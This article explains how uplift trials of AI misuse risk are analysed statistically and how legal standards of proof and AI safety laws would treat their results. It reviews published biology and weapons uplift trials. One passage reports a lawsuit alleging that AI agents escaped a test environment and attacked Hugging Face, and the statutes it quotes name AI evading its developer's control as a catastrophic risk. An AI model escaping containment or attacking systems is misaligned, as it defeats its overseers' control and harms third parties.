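# Statistical significance, trial power and legal standards of proof for AI misuse uplift

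## Uplift trials, significance tests and standards of proof

An uplift trial tests whether an AI model makes people better at a task that could be used to cause harm. Researchers give one group the model and another group only the tools that anyone already has, usually the internet, and count how many in each group succeed. Companies and governments use the results when deciding whether to release a model and how closely to guard it. The trials are small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its trial, which had 153 participants, as the largest public one of its kind.

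Small uplift trials leave the answer uncertain, but a judge or regulator may have to act anyway. Law has its own rules for deciding when the facts are uncertain, and they developed separately from statistics. The two fields share some terms but use them differently, which can mislead. A result can be "significant" to a statistician but trivial to a court, or the reverse.

### Uplift is a comparison

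Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to do a harmful task beyond what other available tools allow. A model that explains a dangerous procedure perfectly gives no uplift if the same person could have done just as well with a search engine. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) likewise count a language model as uplifting novices if they perform better with it than with internet resources alone.

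*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these experiments, lists conflicting definitions of "uplift". RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) defines it in terms of bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the change from one version of a model to the next. The meaning of "no uplift" in a company's document therefore depends on what the company compared the model with. A new model may give no more help than its predecessor even if both give much more than a search engine.

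A trial makes the comparison fair by assigning people to the two groups at random. If volunteers chose for themselves, the more technically able might all pick the model, and their success would reflect their ability. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the handbook on scientific evidence for American judges, explains that random assignment makes the groups likely to be comparable except for the treatment. Some imbalance remains by chance, and statistical tests gauge how much difference chance could make. Randomization does not make the volunteers resemble would-be attackers, or the test task resemble an attack.

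Blinding keeps people's expectations from affecting the results. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who judge the outcome know who received the drug. Participants in an uplift trial know whether they are using a chatbot, but the people who score their work can be blinded, as they were in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

The researchers must also name a primary endpoint, the one outcome used as the main test, before they see any data. If they measured 20 unrelated outcomes and the model affected none of them, there would still be about a 64% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% cut-off. Researchers who picked their endpoint afterwards could then report that outcome as their main result.

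### One invented trial

Suppose 200 volunteers are split at random into two groups of 100. One group can use only the internet, while the other can also use an AI model. Ten people in the internet-only group complete the task, compared with 16 in the model group.

The risk ratio is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. Here it is 16% divided by 10%, or 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio doesn't show how common success is without the model, so rates of 16 in 10,000 with the model and 10 in 10,000 without it would also give 1.6.

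To judge whether luck alone could have produced the gap, a statistician first assumes that the model makes no difference (the null hypothesis). Everyone would then have about the same chance of success, best estimated as 26 out of 200, or 13%. Two groups of 100 would still differ by luck, typically by about 4.8 percentage points (the standard error). The observed gap of 6 points is 1.26 standard errors. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 21% of the time. This probability, 0.21, is called the p-value.

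A result is statistically significant if its p-value falls below a cut-off researchers set in advance, usually 5%. The p-value here does not, so this is a null result. With 10 successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 20 for a significant result.

The choice of test can determine whether a result is significant. A one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the model's favour, halves the p-value to 0.10. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of dividing the successes between the groups instead of using a bell curve, gives 0.29. At 20 successes against 10, the bell-curve method gives 0.048 and Fisher's two-sided test gives 0.07, so the result is significant only under the first. This is a good reason to name the test in advance as well as the endpoint.

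The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.76 to 3.35. The method that produces such an interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated trials. The statistician takes the logarithm of 1.6, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors (each about 0.38 on the logarithmic scale), and converts the results back to ratios. The interval includes 1, which fits the null result, but it also includes 3, so the data are compatible with anything from a model that slightly hinders people to one that triples their success.

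Power is the probability that a trial gives a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. If the true success rates were 10% and 16%, a trial with 100 people per group would reach significance only about 24% of the time. Power would be about 51% if the true rate doubled from 10% to 20%, and about 95% if it tripled to 30%. Because power depends on the size of the effect, calling a study "well powered" means little without stating the effect it was powered to detect. The table shows how the results change if the percentages stay the same and the groups grow.

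| | 100 people per group | 500 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without the model | 10 | 50 |
| Successes with the model | 16 | 80 |
| Risk ratio | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.76 to 3.35 | 1.15 to 2.23 |
| P-value (two-sided) | 0.21 | 0.005 |
| Power, if the true rates are 10% and 16% | 24% | 81% |

The estimated effect is the same in both columns, but the result of the significance test changes because the number of volunteers differs. This is why Kaye and Stern warn that a significant effect can be small and a non-significant one large, and suggest that interval estimates may be more useful to courts than tests.

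### What the numbers do not mean

A p-value is calculated by assuming that there is no relationship, so it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. A p-value of 5% therefore does not mean a 95% probability of uplift. *Statistical Significance at the Supreme Court*, by the consultancy Economists Incorporated, says people commonly misread significance at the 5% level as "I am 95% sure there is a relationship." Kaye and Stern illustrate the error with the United States Senate. In 2024 a senator had a 75% chance of being a man, but the chance that a given man was a senator was practically zero. A federal appeals court made the same mistake in *United States v. Carter* (2014), when it took a p-value of 0.068 to mean that there was only a 6.8% chance that a correlation was due to chance.

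Another invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 100 models, 20 raise success from 10% to 16% and 80 have no effect, and each is tested in the 200-person trial. The 20 helpful models produce about five significant results. The 80 useless ones produce about two in the model's favour, because the 5% false-positive rate is split between results for and against the model. So about five of the seven significant findings of uplift, or roughly 70%, are true. If only 5 of the 100 models were helpful, that share would fall to about a third, even with the same 5% cut-off. The probability that a significant finding of uplift is true depends on the trial's power and on how common real uplift is among the models tested, and the p-value includes neither.

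People misread confidence intervals in a similar way. The 95% is how often intervals calculated by this method would contain the true risk ratio over many trials. It is not the probability that the true ratio lies between 0.76 and 3.35, because the underlying theory treats that ratio as a fixed number that is either inside the interval or outside it. Nor is it the share of repeat trials that would give a ratio within that range, though a federal appeals court read an interval of 0.8 to 3.10 that way in *Turpin v. Merrell Dow* (1992). Kaye and Stern cite a simulation in which a 95% interval contained, on average, only about 83% of the means from repeated studies. The interval also accounts only for chance, so it would give no sign of a problem if half the internet group had secretly used a chatbot.

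A Bayesian analysis does give the kind of statement people want. The analyst states how probable each possible effect seemed before the trial (the prior) and combines this with the data to get a credible interval. This range contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data, the statistical model and the prior.

### Two kinds of error

Chance can cause two kinds of error in a trial. A false positive is a significant result when the model makes no difference, and a false negative is a null result when it does. The 5% convention limits false positives to about one in 20 trials of a model that makes no difference. It doesn't limit false negatives, whose probability is one minus the power. In the invented trial, if the model raised success from 10% to 16%, the result would still be null 76% of the time.

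In a drug trial, this arrangement is cautious because it keeps useless pills off the market. In an uplift trial, the same arrangement favors release. It guards against false positives, which may lead someone to restrict a harmless model, but a false negative may lead someone to release a dangerous one.

The 5% significance level is not a mathematical requirement, and Kaye and Stern call the usual levels "common conventions". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes 0.5% for new causal claims. This stricter level would reduce false positives tenfold, but it would also cut the power of the 200-person trial from 24% to about 6%. Reducing both false positives and missed effects requires more participants or a better measure of success. The American Statistical Association's 2016 principles, which Retraction Watch listed in *We're using a common statistical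 test all wrong* (2016), include advice against basing a policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

### How sure, and who loses

A standard of proof sets how sure a court's fact finder (the jury, or the judge when there is no jury) must be before accepting a claim. American law has three main standards.

Preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, means more likely true than not. *Spotting a Preponderance of the Evidence in the Wild* (Callen, 2018) quotes a treatise according to which even "the thinnest conceivable margin" of belief is enough. Clear and convincing evidence is more demanding, and courts often explain it as "highly probable". It applies, for example, when a state wants to confine someone to a mental hospital or end a parent's rights. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the US Supreme Court treated it as an exception that applies only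 when a statute or the Constitution requires it, or in "certain other rare cases" (quoted by HR Dive). Proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, is the most demanding. Callen cites the philosopher Larry Laudan's view that the jury must acquit if any reasonable explanation favours the defendant, even if a better explanation points to guilt.

Scholars dispute what a preponderance of the evidence involves. Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argue that jurors should choose the best available explanation of the evidence. Callen objects that the best explanation may still be poorly supported, and that jurors should also consider whether there is enough evidence to support any finding. In the invented trial, "the model helps" is arguably the best explanation of 16 successes against 10, but Callen's jurors would also have to decide whether 26 successes in total are enough to support a verdict.

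The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the fact finder is not convinced. It is separate from the standard of proof, which sets how convincing the evidence must be. In *E.M.D. Sales*, workers sued for overtime pay, and the employer claimed that the law exempted them. The employer had to prove the exemption, although it was the defendant. The parties disputed how convincingly it had to do so, and the Court held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough.

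Suppose the invented trial is the only evidence about a model, and the fact finder cannot decide whether the model helps. On the same data and under the same standard, the developer wins if an injured person has to prove uplift, but would lose if a statute required the developer to prove the absence of uplift before release.

### Many trials and one dispute

The 5% rule controls error over a long run of experiments. Someone who tested hundreds of models that give no uplift would know roughly how many false alarms to expect, but not which tests would produce them. A court deciding a single dispute needs to know how probable it is that this model gave uplift, given this evidence, and significance tests do not produce that figure.

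Bayesian methods can estimate how likely it is that a model helps, and Kaye and Stern accept that such answers relate directly to hypotheses of legal interest. But courts have rarely used these methods outside parentage testing and the analysis of mixed DNA samples, and the answers depend on the prior. In the example of 16 successes against 10, an analyst who starts by treating every success rate as equally likely in each group ends up about 89% sure that the model helps at least a little, despite the p-value of 0.21. An analyst who starts out 90% sure that the model adds nothing, and whose only alternative is a rise from 10% to 16%, ends up only about 20% sure that it helps. Under a preponderance standard, the two analysts would reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and each side in a lawsuit would hire the analyst whose prior favored its case.

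## The legal questions on which uplift evidence would be offered

California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most powerful AI models, but none forbids a company to release a model because it gives uplift. They require companies to publish safety documents, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The European Union goes further, requiring developers to assess and reduce their models' largest risks. An uplift trial could be evidence under any of these laws, but a court or regulator would rarely have to decide only whether the model gives uplift.

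### Three claims about uplift

A party could use the same trial to support any of three claims. The first is that the model gives some uplift, however small. The second, which is stronger, is that the uplift reaches a stated size, such as at least doubling the success rate. The third is only that uplift was a foreseeable risk, meaning that a careful developer, given what it knew at the time, would have seen a real possibility that the model would help.

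After the invented trial, with 16 successes against 10, the analyst with the neutral prior would be about 89% sure that the model raised the success rate, about 54% sure that it raised the rate by at least half, and about 25% sure that it at least doubled it. If a preponderance means a probability above 50%, she should accept that the model helps and reject the claim that it at least doubles the success rate.

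When a party has to show that a risk was foreseeable, the probability is part of what it has to prove. An engineer's report might fully convince a court that a dam had a 5% chance of failing, even though the court thought failure was unlikely. Similarly, a 25% chance that a model doubles success is too low to prove doubling, but it could be good evidence of a risk the developer should have foreseen.

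However, a party would not prove a foreseeable risk just by showing that a trial had not excluded a large effect. If that were enough, the least informative trials would be the strongest evidence of risk, because smaller trials tend to have wider confidence intervals. The party would also need some positive reason to expect uplift, such as other test results or the company's own internal warnings.

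### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to "frontier models", which developers train with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, which an archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must also involve a model doing one of three things:

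- giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026.

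Uplift trials are mainly relevant to the weapons item. If an AI agent attacks a computer network by itself, there is no person whose ability a trial could measure.

The definition requires a foreseeable risk of a very large harm, but it sets no threshold for uplift. A rise from 10% to 16% on a laboratory task would therefore not settle whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. Someone would also have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack, whether they could complete the steps the trial left out, and how many people they would harm.

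New York's earlier text was harder to satisfy. *California's SB 53*, a comparison by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the RAISE bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The 2026 amendment replaced that text with California's definition. A risk can be foreseeable without being probable, so a trial that leaves uplift uncertain is more useful to the state under the new wording.

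"Expert-level assistance" also differs from uplift. The laws don't define the term, but the natural comparison is with a human expert's help, not with the internet. A model could double novices' success rate from 1% to 2% and still help them much less than an expert would.

### Information that is already public

All three states exclude a risk from the definition if it comes from information that the public can already get in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, so a developer cannot rely on a competitor's chatbot giving the same answer. A trial that compares a new model with its predecessor does not test whether this exclusion applies.

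The exclusion concerns information, while an uplift trial measures what people manage to do, although the two comparisons look similar. Suppose everything a model tells its users is in published papers, but the model finds the right paper, explains it and spots the user's mistakes. The trial might show large uplift, and the developer could still argue that the information was public. The state would answer that advice about one person's mistake does not exist anywhere in "substantially similar form". The wording supports both arguments, and the trial result would not settle which is right.

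Many search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so people in an internet-only control group may get help from a foundation model without asking for it. That makes the measured uplift smaller than it would be against the sources the exclusion covers. Researchers who expect their trial to serve as evidence under these laws should block or record such summaries.

### What an attorney general would have to prove

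A state can win a penalty without proving that a model gives uplift. SB 53 lists the violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. The ban on false statements covers every frontier developer, but the penalties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have similar lists of violations and raise the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations.

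The penalty provisions in all three states name no standard of proof, so the civil default, a preponderance of the evidence, applies. California's Evidence Code states this default expressly. *E.M.D. Sales* applied the same standard, but it concerned a federal statute and so isn't controlling here.

A trial is most likely to matter in a dispute about a company's statements. If a developer ran the invented trial and announced that its model "provides no uplift", the attorney general could argue that the announcement was misleading because the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. She would have to prove only that the statement misled people in a way that mattered, an issue that *Matrixx v. Siracusano* addressed for drug companies and their investors. SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. It doesn't specify who must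 prove good faith, but California generally requires a party to prove the facts its claim or defense relies on, so the developer would probably have to prove it.

A company's own framework can determine how much uplift the attorney general must prove. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose those thresholds. If a company promised extra safeguards for any model that doubles novices' success, the attorney general would have to prove that a model did so, or that the company skipped the test it had promised. It would be much harder to prove that a company broke a promise only to "consider" uplift. Developers therefore have a reason to write vague thresholds, and the laws do little to stop them.

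Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results in a report when they release a new model. A company that used an uplift trial in its assessment would have to summarize the trial even if the result was null. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit. Under the statute, the auditor checks whether the company complied with its duties, so an auditor could report full compliance for a company with a dangerous model. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an article by the law firm Morrison Foerster, nevertheless calls these "safety audits".

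Only California's whistleblower provisions name standards of proof. They protect employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A worrying trial result might give an employee reasonable cause even if it fell short of statistical significance. An employee who claims she was punished for reporting such a danger must show by a preponderance of the evidence that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report, but neither side has to prove that the model gives uplift.

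Victims of an attack cannot sue for these penalties, but they could still sue under negligence or product liability law, because each statute leaves duties under other laws in place. They would have to prove that the model helped cause their injury, which is a claim about a past event. New York's act expressly preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

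California considered putting much more of the burden on developers. Under SB 1047, as state senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, a developer could avoid the bill's strictest duties if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability. A model had such a capability if it could enable a severe harm that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without it. This was close to a test of uplift, with "significantly" used in its everyday sense.

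Later versions required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August 2024, after objections from AI companies, the legislature changed this to a duty to take "reasonable care", the standard used in negligence law. It also removed criminal penalties for perjury in developers' safety filings. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

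Changing "assurance" to "care" would have changed the value of an inconclusive trial. A developer who had to give assurance about the model could hardly rely on a result of 16 successes against 10, because the interval for the risk ratio extends to 3.35. A duty of care concerns the developer's conduct, so running the trial would count in its favor, and the state would have to argue that a careful company would have run a larger one or added safeguards. In negligence cases, courts often weigh the probability and severity of harm against the cost of preventing it. When the possible harm is thousands of deaths, even a small probability of uplift could justify expensive precautions.

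SB 1047 also had an exclusion for public information, which covered information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a "covered model", meaning one of the very large models that the bill regulated. A smaller or older chatbot could therefore count as a public source under SB 1047, but it cannot under SB 53.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act places the burden on developers more directly. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses "systemic risk", if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can contest this before the European Commission with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model poses no such risk. Unless those arguments convince the Commission, the model keeps its classification. A null result from an underpowered trial would only weakly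 support such an argument, and even a strong result on biology would not address other systemic risks.

Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its description of weapons risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors, and it lists human uplift studies as a possible evaluation method. Companies that sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin for uncertainty, and commit to release a model only if its risks meet them. They explain their reasoning in a report to the AI Office, the Commission office that supervises these models. The office doesn't have to approve the report before release.

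The code sets no standard of proof equivalent to "more likely than not". A signatory must show that risk is acceptable, so uncertainty about uplift counts against release as far as the company's safety margin accounts for it. A company that runs a small trial needs a larger margin but decides for itself how large, much as American developers choose their own thresholds.

To fine a developer, the Commission must show an intentional or negligent breach. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's original timetable, this power began in August 2026. The act sets no standard of proof for fines. In *Commission v CK Telecoms* (2023), a merger case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission had to show only that its conclusion was more likely than not. It is uncertain whether judges would apply the same test to fines for AI developers.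 The Commission can also demand safeguards if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, which requires less evidence than proving that the model gives uplift.

### Burdens and standards by proceeding

The table sets out who would have to persuade whom in five kinds of proceeding.

| Proceeding | What the trial would help to prove | Who must persuade whom | Standard |
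|---|---|---|---|
| Civil enforcement of SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 | A misleading statement about risk, or uplift of the size named in the company's framework | The attorney general must persuade a court | None in the penalty provisions; preponderance by default |
| Punitive damages in California, or common-law fraud in New York | That the company knew of uplift and hid it or consciously ignored the danger | The injured party must persuade the fact finder | Clear and convincing evidence |
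| Criminal prosecution, for example under the federal biological weapons statute | At most, background to what the defendant did and knew | The prosecutor must persuade the fact finder | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Agency rulemaking | A risk of uplift serious enough to justify a rule | The agency must justify the rule; a challenger must persuade a court to strike it down | Usually a rational basis in the record |
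| Condition before release, as in the EU code | That any uplift leaves the risk acceptable | The developer must satisfy its own criteria and explain them to the AI Office | Acceptable risk, with a safety margin |

The "clear and convincing evidence" standard would rarely apply to the size of the uplift itself. To win punitive damages in California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud to that standard, so an email in which an executive dismissed a worrying result might matter more than the risk ratio. For an ordinary fraud claim, California requires only a preponderance of the evidence, while New York requires clear and convincing evidence.

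Evidence from an uplift trial would matter even less in a criminal case. The federal biological weapons statute punishes people who knowingly develop such weapons, or who knowingly assist a foreign state or an organization in doing so. Uplift is not an element of the crime, so a defendant who knowingly gave useless help could still be guilty. The statute does require knowledge, and a developer who lacked it would not be guilty even if its model greatly helped a stranger. The AI provisions of the three state laws do not make it a crime to release a dangerous model.

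Rulemaking is more open to uncertain evidence. An agency predicts what might happen across a whole industry, and a reviewing court generally examines whether the agency's reasoning was sound. New York's act lets an office in the Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. The act's rulemaking clause does not mention a power to ban models that give uplift.

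State law imposes some conditions before release, but they have little to do with safety. From 2027, New York and Illinois will bar large developers from operating frontier models there without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company could file it without testing any models.

### Lawsuits and bills at the end of 2026

No court appears to have ruled on an uplift trial yet. This is hard to confirm because many trial-court orders go unpublished, but the laws are very new. SB 53, for example, has been in force only since January 2026.

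The most prominent enforcement case so far concerns escaped AI agents rather than misuse uplift. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its first page, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

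No uplift trial could settle that case, because the agents acted without a human attacker. The case does show how a state might use a developer's own knowledge and warnings to argue foreseeability in an uplift case, and that prosecutors can bring claims about AI risk under older, broader laws. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits. SB 53's own penalty provision allows only fines.

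Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would limit new state requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, though one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. As of late November, no federal statute had overridden the state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If Congress lets the government block models, the effect of an inconclusive trial will depend on whether the government or the developer bears the burden of persuasion.

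## What the published uplift trials found and how they decided

Companies and research institutes have published only a handful of uplift trials, most of them on biology. RAND ran one of the first, a 2024 exercise in which teams planned an imaginary attack. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial at Amazon. Anthropic publishes its trials in system cards, the reports it issues with new models. The table lists these trials and the two from February 2026, by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and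 colleagues.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Main outcome | Result | Interval or p-value | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | 15 teams | Summer 2023 | Viability of a written attack plan | Little difference | p = 0.64 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI (January 2024) | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 (2023) | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | Experts +0.88, students +0.25 | Not significant after correction | At most a mild uplift; inconclusive |
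| Anthropic (2025) | About 8 to 10 | Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 | Plans for acquiring a weapon | Notable gain | – | Contributed to stricter safeguards |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues (December 2025) | 10 | ChatGPT o1 | Finishing a laboratory task at the first attempt | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 | p = 0.52 | Underpowered; consistent with uplift |
| Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) | 57 | Mid-2025 | Accuracy on biology problems | Odds ratio 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 | Substantial uplift |
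| Hong and colleagues (February 2026) | 153 | Mid-2025 | Finishing three laboratory tasks | Risk ratio 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62; p = 0.759 | No substantial rise in completion; modest benefit |
| Anthropic (2026) | 33 | Claude Mythos Preview | Experts' scores for written protocols | 0.64 against 0.37 | Significant | Better plans, but none fully viable |
| Gupta and colleagues (July 2026) | 527 | Unnamed, pre-release | Experts' ratings of attack plans | Passed Amazon's test in one domain of four | Corrected 5% cut-off, plus other conditions | Material uplift only for radiological plans |

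The Los Alamos p-value comes from a two-sided Fisher's exact test on the pilot's counts. The trials measured different things, and the researchers used different rules to decide what counted as uplift, so some of these results look contradictory.

### Trials with very few people

RAND compared teams that had only the internet with teams that also had a language model. Gupta and colleagues report that the viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly. A trial with 15 teams, split as evenly as possible, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the model improves plans by about one and a half standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

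In a pilot at Los Alamos, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. The risk ratio is 3, but the difference is far from statistically significant. With one success in the internet group, it would have been significant only if all five people in the ChatGPT group had succeeded. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot did not show what either group could do alone.

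Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that their pilot was too small for a significant result. They also argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to record in detail where people get stuck. Such records can reveal problems like one from early sessions, when a version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. But a regulator cannot determine from even a detailed description whether three successes against one reflect the model or luck.

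Anthropic's 2025 trials were similarly small. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies had 8 to 10 participants, and that the gains in Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to place Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3. A company can add safeguards on evidence too weak to persuade a court, so Anthropic did not have to prove uplift to a legal standard first.

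### OpenAI and the Bonferroni correction

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants completed five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult people found it.

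Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. The two groups used different versions of the model, so these results do not show that experts benefit more from AI. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

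None of the differences in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial was significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. OpenAI compared five outcomes on five tasks for two kinds of participant, making 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one significant result without a correction. OpenAI doesn't state what number it divided by, but dividing by 50 would give a cut-off of 0.1%.

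Such a low cut-off makes real effects much harder to detect. Suppose GPT-4 improved experts' accuracy on one task by enough that a test with 25 people per group would detect the gain 80% of the time at the usual 5% cut-off. At a 0.1% cut-off, the same test would detect it only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample was large enough to detect only very large effects.

OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and made no correction. OpenAI did not specify in the footnote whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.

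Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction. In his view, it exists to prevent p-hacking, in which someone runs many tests with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever one is significant. He argued that OpenAI needed only one test to answer its obvious question of whether people with GPT-4 would be more accurate. Marcus thought that OpenAI had, probably by accident, done the opposite of p-hacking and hidden a significant result. He added that groups of 25 are small, and that a null result cannot prove there is no effect.

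Marcus has a good case that total accuracy was the natural main test. However, OpenAI listed five outcomes without making any of them the primary endpoint, and Marcus chose total accuracy after the results were public. He also noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored high on one task, against one of the 25 without it, and described the GPT-4 group as four times more likely to succeed. A one-sided Fisher's test on those numbers gives a p-value of 0.17, even before correcting for his having picked that task from several. Finally, he compared the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coin flips all landing tails, which has a one in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so a few unusually able people in the GPT-4 group could have produced all five gains.

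OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by naming total accuracy as the primary endpoint for each group in advance. It would then have had two main tests, each with a cut-off of 2.5%, and could have treated everything else as exploratory.

OpenAI also wrote that many modern statistical methods aim to minimize false positives, while false negatives may do much more harm in tests of dangerous models. By that reasoning, the correction it used was a poor choice, because it accepts many more false negatives in return for fewer false positives. OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" is also stronger than its test supports. A null result can set an upper limit on uplift only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude larger effects.

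### One laboratory trial, several answers

Hong and colleagues, most of them from the research organization Active Site, ran the largest laboratory trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day. One group had only the internet, while the other could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had goals, equipment and a list of supplies, some of them unnecessary, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

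The primary endpoint was completing three tasks that together model, with harmless materials, how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with the models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), and the one-sided p-value is 0.759. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

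Hong and colleagues also analyzed the data in other ways. The table shows when they chose each analysis. Unblinding is when researchers learn who was in which group.

| Analysis | When chosen | Risk ratio | 95% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, all participants | Before the trial | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | Before unblinding | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | 0.059 |
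| Cell culture, people who kept to the protocol | Before unblinding | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.63 | 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | After the results | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 (credible interval) | None |

Cell culture, the task of keeping living cells healthy through several rounds of growth, was one of the three core tasks. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without them. The one-sided p-value was just above the 0.05 cut-off, and a two-sided test would give about 0.10.

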